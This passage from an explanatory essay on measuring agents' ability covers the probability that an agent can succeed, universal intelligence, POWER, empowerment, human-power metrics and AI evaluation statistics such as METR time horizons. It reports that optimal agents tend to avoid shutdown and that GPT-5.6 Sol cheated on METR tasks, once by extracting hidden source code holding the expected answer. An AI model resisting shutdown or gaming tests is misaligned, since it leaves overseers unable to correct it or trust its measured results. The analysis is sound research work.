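Mandelkern's probabilities are his own intuitions, supported by what he calls informal polling and by the speakers he consulted. People often reason badly about probability, so these judgements could be mistakes. He replies that people usually recognise a fallacy once it is explained, but he knows of no explanation that would persuade someone to lower Susie's chance from 0.001 to 0. He also relies on the simpler judgement that Susie might be able to hit the bullseye, which involves no numbers. Anyone who dismisses all judgements about language has to give up Kenny's argument too, because it rests on the same kind of evidence.

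A harder objection to answer is that people might be reporting how good Ginger is, as we did with Nadia, rather than the probability that a yes-or-no claim is true. Ginger's case shows only that they aren't reporting the chance that she will score. On either interpretation, the answer is her chance of scoring if she tries, so we can't tell from the number alone which they have in mind.

Mandelkern's example of a lift illustrates the ambiguity. The cord has a 30% chance of snapping if the lift is loaded with 3,000 pounds, and he puts the probability that the lift is able to carry that load at 70%. This sounds right if the cord is either strong enough or too weak and we don't know which. But if we know that the cord snaps at random on three in ten trips with that load, an engineer would more naturally say that the lift can't carry 3,000 pounds, and be quite sure of it.

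Mandelkern, Boylan and Santorio cite no experiment that varies an agent's success rate and records when people say that the agent "can" succeed. Such an experiment could give each participant one success rate, such as 0.001, 0.2 or 0.9, and ask either whether the agent can succeed or how likely it is that the agent can. If people apply a threshold, their estimates of likelihood should be near 0 for low rates and near 1 for high ones. If Mandelkern is right, their estimates should be close to the success rate. Individual answers would matter more than averages, because an average of 0.2 could also come from one person in five answering 1 and the rest answering 0.

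### Weak ability or luck

Suppose Nadia takes one shot, with a best success probability of 0.2, and has only one way of shooting. The views describe her differently.

| View | Before the shot | If she scores | If she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability comes in degrees | She is able to degree 0.2 | No change | No change |
| Ability requires a probability of at least 0.9 | She isn't able to | She still wasn't able to, and was lucky | She wasn't able to |
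| Boylan | Indeterminate | She was able to | She wasn't able to |
| Mandelkern | There is a 0.2 probability that she is able to | She was able to | She wasn't able to |

On Boylan and Mandelkern's view, Nadia may be able to score on one shot but not on the next, even though her skill hasn't changed. This fits some uses of "able", but it implies that a player who misses a shot was not able to make it in the way she tried. Storrs‑Fox allows a specific ability to be fallible, so on his view she may have been able to make the shot that way and still missed.

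Mandelkern's view is still compatible with using success probability as a measure. As with the two archers under the conditional analysis, we can count the shots Nadia is able to make, which is about a fifth of the total over a long run. A low fraction then measures a weak general ability, even if "she can score" is false on most occasions.

The control requirement raises a harder problem, because the probability of success doesn't show where the success comes from. Santorio imagines Ben, a mediocre dart player whose friend Camille, a magician, will cast a spell that guides his dart to the target. Ben's probability of hitting the target is 1, but it doesn't sound right to say he is able to hit it.

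When an agent's probability of success is low, it helps to ask whether skill contributes to it. If Nadia's chance falls from 0.2 to 0.01 when she shoots with her eyes closed, most of the 0.2 comes from her skill, and we have good reason to call it a weak ability. If Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws no matter how carefully she aims, her success is better described as luck.

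## How can ability be summed over many goals?

Nadia makes only one free throw in five, but she may be an excellent passer, cook and chess player. Her probability of success at one goal can't measure her overall ability. To measure that, we need to decide which goals to count, how much weight to give each one, and how to combine the scores.

The rule for combining scores can matter as much as the weights. Suppose a specialist reaches three goals with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0, while a generalist reaches each with probability 0.6. If we weight the goals equally and average the probabilities, both score 0.6. If we square the probabilities before averaging, which rewards reliability, the specialist leads by 0.54 to 0.36. If we use only each agent's lowest probability, the generalist leads by 0.6 to 0.

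Researchers have proposed three well-known measures of this kind. Universal intelligence scores what an agent actually does across many environments, while POWER and empowerment score what an agent's position allows it to do, whether or not the agent would use that position well.

### Reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and concluded that their shared core is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The environment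 determines what earns a reward, so each environment includes a goal.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by the probability of each action after each possible history |
| μ | An environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward after each possible history |
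| E | All environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The expected total reward of π in μ |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of program |

If an environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, V is the probability that the strategy π succeeds. Universal intelligence therefore generalizes a weighted sum of success probabilities to environments with partial rewards.

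The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They imagine a questioner who points to one 10-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note after each "yes" and nothing after each "no". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive by luck, but the player who follows the pattern does better on average when simple environments have more weight.

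A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every agent's score.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Program length | Weight | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
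| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.250 | 0.256 |

B is perfect in the most complex environment, where A gets nothing, but this adds only 0.03 to B's score. The formula also doesn't take a maximum over strategies, so if A could do better but doesn't, its score stays at 0.25.

### The best that a position allows

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and then average over many such functions:

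POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s, R) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, and V\*(s, R) is the highest expected total reward any strategy can collect from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over reward functions, weighted by their probability under a distribution D. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The fraction at the front turns the remaining total into an average reward per step.

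If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3. If it can visit the second state only every other step, its POWER is between these values, and is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

POWER is an average of maxima, like Maisy's probability of opening the safe when her strategy may depend on the combination. Letting the strategy depend on the goal is often reasonable, since people usually know what they want before they act. But the maximum also covers strategies that the agent has no way of finding. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that there is a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They therefore also consider a version that drops the assumption of optimal play.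 If optimal play is assumed, Boris and Bobby have the same POWER in the same chess position, because the same strategy is best for both.

The measure was created to study whether AI agents would tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. The result applies to optimal agents, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. Seeking more POWER is also not optimal for every goal. In one of their examples, a state with a POWER of 3/4 is the best next step for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

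### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It needs no goals or rewards. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a measure of how much an agent can influence its environment and perceive that influence. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, or to later states of the world:

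empowerment(s) = maximum of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A at random.

A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state that follows. I(A; S′) is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much we could learn about the action by seeing the result. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two terms:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ given A).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the agent can bring about many different states, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result.

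If a lamp's switch always works, someone who sets it to "on" or "off" at random creates 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state. Knowing her action removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of what she chose one time in ten, knowing her action leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her empowerment is 0.53 bits. If the switch has no effect on the lamp, her empowerment is 0. Without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach.

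The random choice in the formula only serves to measure the channel. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent driven by empowerment wouldn't choose its actions this way, since the measure concerns how the agent *could* affect the world. For example, someone who always leaves the lamp off has as much empowerment as someone who switches it on and off all day.

### A choice among n outcomes

Suppose an agent can choose any one of n final outcomes and then stays with it. The values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent learns them before choosing. Its POWER is the expected value of the best outcome.

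The best value is at most x only if all n values are at most x, which has probability xⁿ. The probability that the best value exceeds x is therefore 1 − xⁿ. Adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives the average:

expected best value = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

Empowerment is log₂ n, because the agent can reliably bring about n different states.

| Number of outcomes | Expected best value | Empowerment |
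|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 bits |

Doubling the number of outcomes always adds 1 bit of empowerment, but it adds less and less to the expected best value, which cannot exceed 1. A new outcome helps the agent only if it is better than all the old ones. With n old outcomes, the probability of this is 1/(n + 1), and when it happens, the best value rises by 1/(n + 2) on average. The expected gain is the product of these two numbers, so a fifth outcome adds 1/5 × 1/6, or about 0.03. The fifth outcome also raises empowerment because the agent can reach one more state, even if it would never choose that state.

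The expected best value flattens this quickly only because we chose uniform values. Suppose instead that each outcome is worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, as when someone is looking for a rare cure. The expected best value for n outcomes is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.010, 0.020 and 0.039 for one, two and four outcomes, so it almost doubles each time the number of outcomes doubles.

An agent's actual reward may be much lower than its position allows. If it picks an outcome at random, its average reward is 0.5, however many outcomes there are. Choosing this way would lower its universal intelligence score but not its POWER or empowerment.

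### Dependence on the weights

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the machines. This is a small correction when measuring complexity, but each extra bit of complexity halves a weight, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

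In the example with three environments, lengthening the second program from 3 bits to 4 changes the ranking. A's score falls to 0.225 and B's to 0.219, which puts A ahead.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of weights can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action in one environment. In that environment, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever. Leike and Hutter give this environment 0.999 of the total weight and divide the rest among all the others. An agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001.

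The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that gets the highest possible score under the weights it was built for. Other weights bring its score as close to 0 as we like while another agent scores almost 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some choice of weights gives it almost the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter also estimate the translation lengths for a rigged machine that makes an agent stick to a given policy unless it expects a reward below 0.001. This machine needs at most ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translation in the other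 direction is longer because it has to include the policy. But a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description, so a limit on length would have to be strict to exclude a machine rigged with it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The weights do seem to describe what an agent should expect before it has any evidence. But to judge how useful an agent would be in a particular job, it makes more sense to weight environments by how common they are, as the hospital manager did with the surgeons' patients.

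POWER depends just as much on its distribution D. Turner and colleagues note that if D contains only a function that rewards being in a dead end, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. They respond by comparing states across many distributions. Suppose the left path leads to outcome a, and the right path lets the agent choose b or c. One of the three outcomes is worth 1 and the others 0. The right path is better if the valuable outcome is b or c, which is true in two of the three ways of assigning the rewards. More generally, if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

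This is a better foundation than any single distribution, but it still depends on how we divide the world into states. For example, an agent on the left path might also be able to paint its front door one of three colours. If we count each colour as a separate outcome, the left path has three options and the right path has two. This reverses the comparison, even though the agent may not care what colour its door is.

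### Differences that don't matter

Empowerment has this problem in a sharper form, because it counts every difference the agent can make. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the resulting error can be as large as we like. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three turns. An assistant can give her one of two control panels:

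- **The switch panel** has seven switches that she can flip freely, but none of them affects any of her goals.
- **The goal panel** has four buttons, each of which achieves one of her goals.

With the switch panel, she can flip one of seven switches or do nothing on each of three turns, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the goal panel, she can press one of four buttons once, on any of the three turns, or never press one, so there are 13 possible courses and her empowerment is 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would choose the switch panel, even though she can't use it to achieve anything she might want.

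Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole courses of events, but counting only the final states gives the same ranking. She can leave the switches in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while the goal panel has five final states, or 2.3 bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* uses an even simpler case of the same kind in a 2026 proof, where an agent can set an m-bit variable unrelated to the hidden quantity of interest and so has m bits of empowerment over that variable.

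POWER has the same flaw if we give every final state its own independent value. The expected best value is then 64/65 for the switch panel and 5/6 for the goal panel. We can correct this by choosing a distribution over reward functions that don't depend on the switches.

Empowerment allows a similar correction. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to count only the parts of the state that the agent wants to control. With a sensor that shows only which goal the person has reached, the switch panel gives her 0 bits and the goal panel still gives her 2.3. But choosing the sensor means deciding which differences matter, so the corrected measure depends on a judgement about goals.

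We can't avoid the choice when outcomes are continuous. If an archer can place an arrow anywhere along a one-metre line without noise, her empowerment is infinite, because the arrow can land in infinitely many places. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids the infinity by fixing a resolution. The archer has about 3.3 bits of empowerment if we distinguish positions 10 centimetres apart, and about 6.6 bits if we distinguish positions 1 centimetre apart.

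We also have to choose how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd, so it never settles on a long-run value. In another, two states have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. Counting whole courses of events, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, is one way to account for that control.

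### What we can calculate

A practical test can only approximate an agent's universal intelligence, because the exact score depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. We can find short programs that describe an environment, but no general method can confirm that we have found the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore say that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward.

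We can compute POWER in small worlds, but this requires finding the best strategy for every reward function in the distribution. In larger worlds, we could sample reward functions, solve each one and average the results.

Empowerment is easy to calculate when there is no noise and the agent has few actions, because we only have to count the states it can reach. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when there is noise, a standard method called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the channel capacity. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies the same algorithm to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. We can calculate each state's empowerment separately, without first working out the values of neighbouring states. However, the number of action sequences grows quickly with their length. An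 agent with four actions has more than a million sequences of ten steps, so researchers often use only a sample. For continuous actions and sensors, empowerment can generally only be approximated.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that combines the goals in POWER with the bits in empowerment. They want AI systems to protect and increase human power without having to guess what each person currently wants. A person's power in a state s is

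W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, where the sum runs over every goal g that the person might have.

V(s, g) is the probability that a person would attain goal g if she pursued it. The exponent ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability counts, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power, just as a choice among n outcomes gives her log₂ n bits of empowerment.

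The measures can differ when there is noise. Suppose one person chooses between two certain outcomes, and another chooses between two coin tosses. Each toss leads to one of two outcomes, and all four outcomes are different.

| Measure | Two certain outcomes | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected best value (uniform values) | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Human power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | log₂(4 × 0.5) = 1 bit |
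| Human power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits |

Empowerment is the same in both cases because you can always tell from the outcome which toss the person chose. But she can't attain any particular outcome with a probability above 0.5. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for this difference when ζ = 2. It also gives the specialist from the start of this section 0.70 bits and the generalist 0.11, whereas with ζ = 1 they are equal.

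In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that the person can't attain must not change her power, and her power across two unrelated situations must equal the sum of her power in each. They also require that moving some probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases her power, so ζ must be greater than 1.

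That last requirement is debatable. With ζ = 2, someone who is certain to attain one goal and can't attain another has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. Someone who could attain either with probability 0.7 has log₂ 0.98, which is slightly below 0. The first person counts as more powerful even though she has no choice. Heitzig and Potham take the opposite view when they combine the power of several people, where moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total.

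Heitzig and Potham calculate the probability V(s, g) from a model of how the person would really behave, including her habits, mistakes and limited information, rather than from the best she could do. If she could leave a building by four doors but would only find two of them, she has 1 bit of power instead of 2. In the 2025 version, she also expects an AI system to do the worst thing its commitments allow. A system can therefore increase her power by making a promise, because she can then rely on that promise in her plans.

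The person's power in a one-step choice is at least as great as her empowerment if she is fully rational, each outcome is a separate goal, and ζ is 1. The switch that fails one time in ten gives her log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of power and 0.53 bits of empowerment. But if she has mixed up "on" and "off", she attains each goal with probability 0.1, and her power falls to log₂ 0.2, about −2.3 bits. Her empowerment stays the same because the switch still affects the lamp just as much.

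Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this kind of mix-up using goal revelation, their term for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that people who can reliably attain their goals must also reveal them, and that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment. But people can reveal their goals without being able to attain them reliably, and empowerment can exceed goal revelation. For example, suppose each of two buttons gives a person what she wants with probability 0.9. If someone secretly swaps the wires and she keeps pressing the same buttons, she never gets what she wants. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal from the result, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap. She could fix the problem if she noticed the swap, so a measure of her power has to include what she knows.

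In ordinary cases too, the best state often depends on which of the three quantities is used. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and no wires were crossed. The best state was the same under empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by the person's power in only 41.8%.

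Empowerment can also measure what an agent does. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) calculates mutual information under the policy an AI agent actually follows, instead of taking the maximum, and calls the result "effective empowerment". If rewards are spread uniformly over states, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the agent's average reward, so it could measure capability without a list of goals. But mutual information is 0 when the action never varies, so an agent that always takes the single best action in each state would have no effective empowerment, however well it performs.

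## How is ability estimated from performance?

In the examples so far, we knew the probabilities. For a real agent, we usually have only a record of its successes and failures, and have to estimate its ability from that.

### A success rate is a lower bound

Suppose we watch the traveller at the river 1,000 times, with two turns each time, and she gets across 700 times. We would expect about that many crossings if she always takes the bridge. Her best success probability is 0.81, but we can't learn this from the record because she never tries the ford.

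A success rate estimates the success probability of the strategy the agent actually followed. This can't exceed the agent's best success probability, that is,

V(α) ≥ S(π, α)

whichever strategy π the agent followed. Switching between strategies doesn't help, because an average of several success probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. Apart from sampling error, then, the success rate is a lower bound on the agent's ability.

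The bound applies only to circumstances like those in which we watched the agent. A record from a dry summer, when the river is low, may overstate what the traveller can do in spring. The bound is also valid only if everything we counted as a success really was one.

A high rate is more informative than a low one. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time, its best strategy can't be much better, but a rate of 0.1 is compatible with any ability from 0.1 to 1. (Universal intelligence has no such gap, because it scores only what the agent does.)

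### What a run of trials can show

Suppose an archer hits the target 30 times in a row. Her failure rate may still be above 0, but it is unlikely to be very high. If it is f and the shots are independent, the probability of n shots without a miss is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

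| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| 30 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Showing threshold ability at level 0.9 with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and level 0.99 takes 299. One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we knew before the trials.

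By the same calculation, 30 misses in a row would put the archer's success rate below about 0.1, but only for the way she was shooting. She might be able to shoot better, so the misses don't set a maximum for her ability the way 30 hits set a minimum.

The trials also have to be independent. If Omar opens a door 30 times with the same key, we learn that this key fits this door, but not that he would open the next door with the next key he picks up. Similarly, asking a pupil one question 30 times tells us much less about her arithmetic than asking 30 different questions.

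### Confirmations and disconfirmations

We often have to judge an ability from far fewer than 30 trials. Troquard (2019), in *Tracking and managing deemed abilities*, gives the example of a website that lists sellers of rare media. A client wants two original copies of *Robinson Crusoe*, and two sellers each offer one. The first sends its copy. The second can't, because it has no stock and buys from a third seller, which has temporarily stopped trading. The website's manager couldn't have known this from the listings and has to learn from experience which sellers can deliver.

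In Troquard's logic, an agent is "deemed able" to do something only from a confirmation until the next disconfirmation. The logic does not specify what counts as a confirmation. In one version, each success is a confirmation and each failed attempt is a disconfirmation.

In that version, an agent counts as able exactly when its latest attempt succeeded. Over a long run, the archer who hits nine times in ten counts as able 90% of the time, and the one who hits once in ten does so 10% of the time. Both keep gaining and losing this status although their skill never changes. Troquard acknowledges that one case is enough to change the verdict either way and suggests adding numerical thresholds.

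Even a small change helps. Suppose an agent gains the status only after two successes in a row and loses it only after two failures in a row. If it succeeds with probability p and fails with probability q = 1 − p, the ratio of time with the status to time without it works out as

(1 + q)p² / ((1 + p)q²).

The rule then classifies the better archer as able about 98% of the time and the weaker one about 2% of the time, but it takes longer to detect a real change, such as an injury.

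Troquard also covers groups and deadlines. If two groups achieve different things at the same moment, this confirms that together they can do both. The moment must be the same, because if John turns a light on and Mary turns it off an hour later, that doesn't show they can have it both on and off. In another version, a seller that misses an agreed deadline loses its status, even if it might deliver eventually.

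An agent with no record does not count as able. This default is sensible for a website, where a client who trusts the wrong seller loses an order. A prison governor who wonders whether an inmate can pick a lock would do better to assume that the inmate can.

### Ability minus difficulty

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks were. A pupil who gets half the questions right on a hard test may be better at mathematics than one who gets 80% right on an easy test. Psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities and traits, has a standard way of separating the two. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each person has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

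P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the same as saying that the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

When ability equals difficulty, the odds of success are even. A person's ability is therefore the difficulty of the questions she gets right half the time. For 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, so her ability must exceed the difficulty by ln 4, or about 1.39.

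| Probability of success | Odds | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

If the questions on the hard test have difficulty 2, the pupil who got half of them right has an ability of about 2. If the questions on the easy test have difficulty 0, the other pupil has an ability of about 1.39. In practice, we estimate abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. We can choose where to put the zero because only differences matter.

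If someone answers every question correctly, no finite ability fits best, since a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. We learn only that her ability is well above the difficulty of the questions.

The model also assumes that one number for each person and one for each task are enough to determine the probability of success. If one person is more likely than another to succeed at one task, she must then be more likely to succeed at all of them. The two surgeons violate this assumption, because Surgeon A does better with ordinary patients and Surgeon B does better with high-risk ones. A single score for each surgeon would hide the difference that matters most to a high-risk patient.

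### Task length as difficulty

Researchers who test AI systems have applied the same idea, using the length of a task as a measure of its difficulty. The best-known results are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts an 80% success rate. These estimates come from more than a hundred software tasks. They describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs.

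METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If we take logarithms, this is the Rasch model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that β can differ between models. The margin needed for 80% success is then ln 4 divided by β.

On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is about 10.7 times the second, which gives a steepness β of ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The 99% figure deserves little trust because it depends on the shape of the curve far from its midpoint. Confirming 99% reliability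 directly would take about 300 successes in a row.

The reported horizon therefore depends on the reliability we choose. The 50% horizon may matter to someone who can easily check the result and start again, but anyone who can't would be unwise to give this model a four-hour task.

The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty in the estimates for recent models, which had been passing most of the shorter tasks. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise.

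### When the agent cheats

A larger set of tasks doesn't help if we can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

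| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

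Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of equal length. It solves 40 honestly, fails 20 honestly and cheats on 40. Its success rate is 0.4 if we count cheating as failure, 0.8 if we count it as success, and 40/60, or about 0.67, if we discard those attempts. If it hadn't cheated, its success rate would have been between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on how many of those 40 tasks it solved. The 0.67 estimate is right only if the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the rest, but an agent has the most reason to cheat on tasks it doesn't expect to solve honestly.

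Counting cheating as failure gives the safest lower bound on an agent's ability to solve the tasks as intended. If we count it as success, we instead measure the agent's ability to get the scoring program to record a pass. That ability is also worth knowing, but we shouldn't express it in hours of expert work.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a newer figure for an OpenAI model released in September 2026. The model was tested without chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that such models usually write out before answering. Its 50% horizon is roughly estimated at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model passes nearly all the tasks. As with the pupil who answers everything correctly, the results put a tighter limit on how low its ability could be than on how high. We can't compare this estimate with METR's figures,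 because forbidding written reasoning removes many of the model's strategies.

### At least once, or every time

A 50% horizon is also ambiguous. A model that passes half its attempts at tasks of a given length may have an even chance on each task, or it may always pass half of the tasks and never pass the others. We can tell these cases apart by giving the model each task several times.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then in k attempts

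Pr(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and Pr(all succeed) = pᵏ.

With p = 0.5 and k = 8, the first is 0.996 and the second is 0.004.

| | Every task succeeds half the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one of 8 attempts succeeds | 0.996 | 0.5 |
| All 8 attempts succeed | 0.004 | 0.5 |

The any-of-k figure is appropriate when failures do little harm and we can recognise a success, as when someone tries combinations on a safe. A company that lets an AI system handle refunds needs the all-of-k figure, because each wrong refund affects a customer.

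With enough attempts, the any-of-k figure approaches 1 for any task with a nonzero chance of success. Even Susie, who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, would hit it at least once in 3,000 throws with probability 0.95. To separate reliable solving from lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies threshold ability to each problem separately, counting a problem as within a language model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a set minimum.

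Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how far real systems are from succeeding every time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks:

- **GAIA** has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.
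- **τ-bench** simulates customer service for an airline. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Each model attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They measured the consistency of the outcomes as

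C = average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks,

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task adds 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails. In the table above, C would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second if we knew the exact probabilities.

Consistency was low for all the models, which often failed tasks they had solved before. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability, which also included factors such as how well a model predicted its own failures, improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

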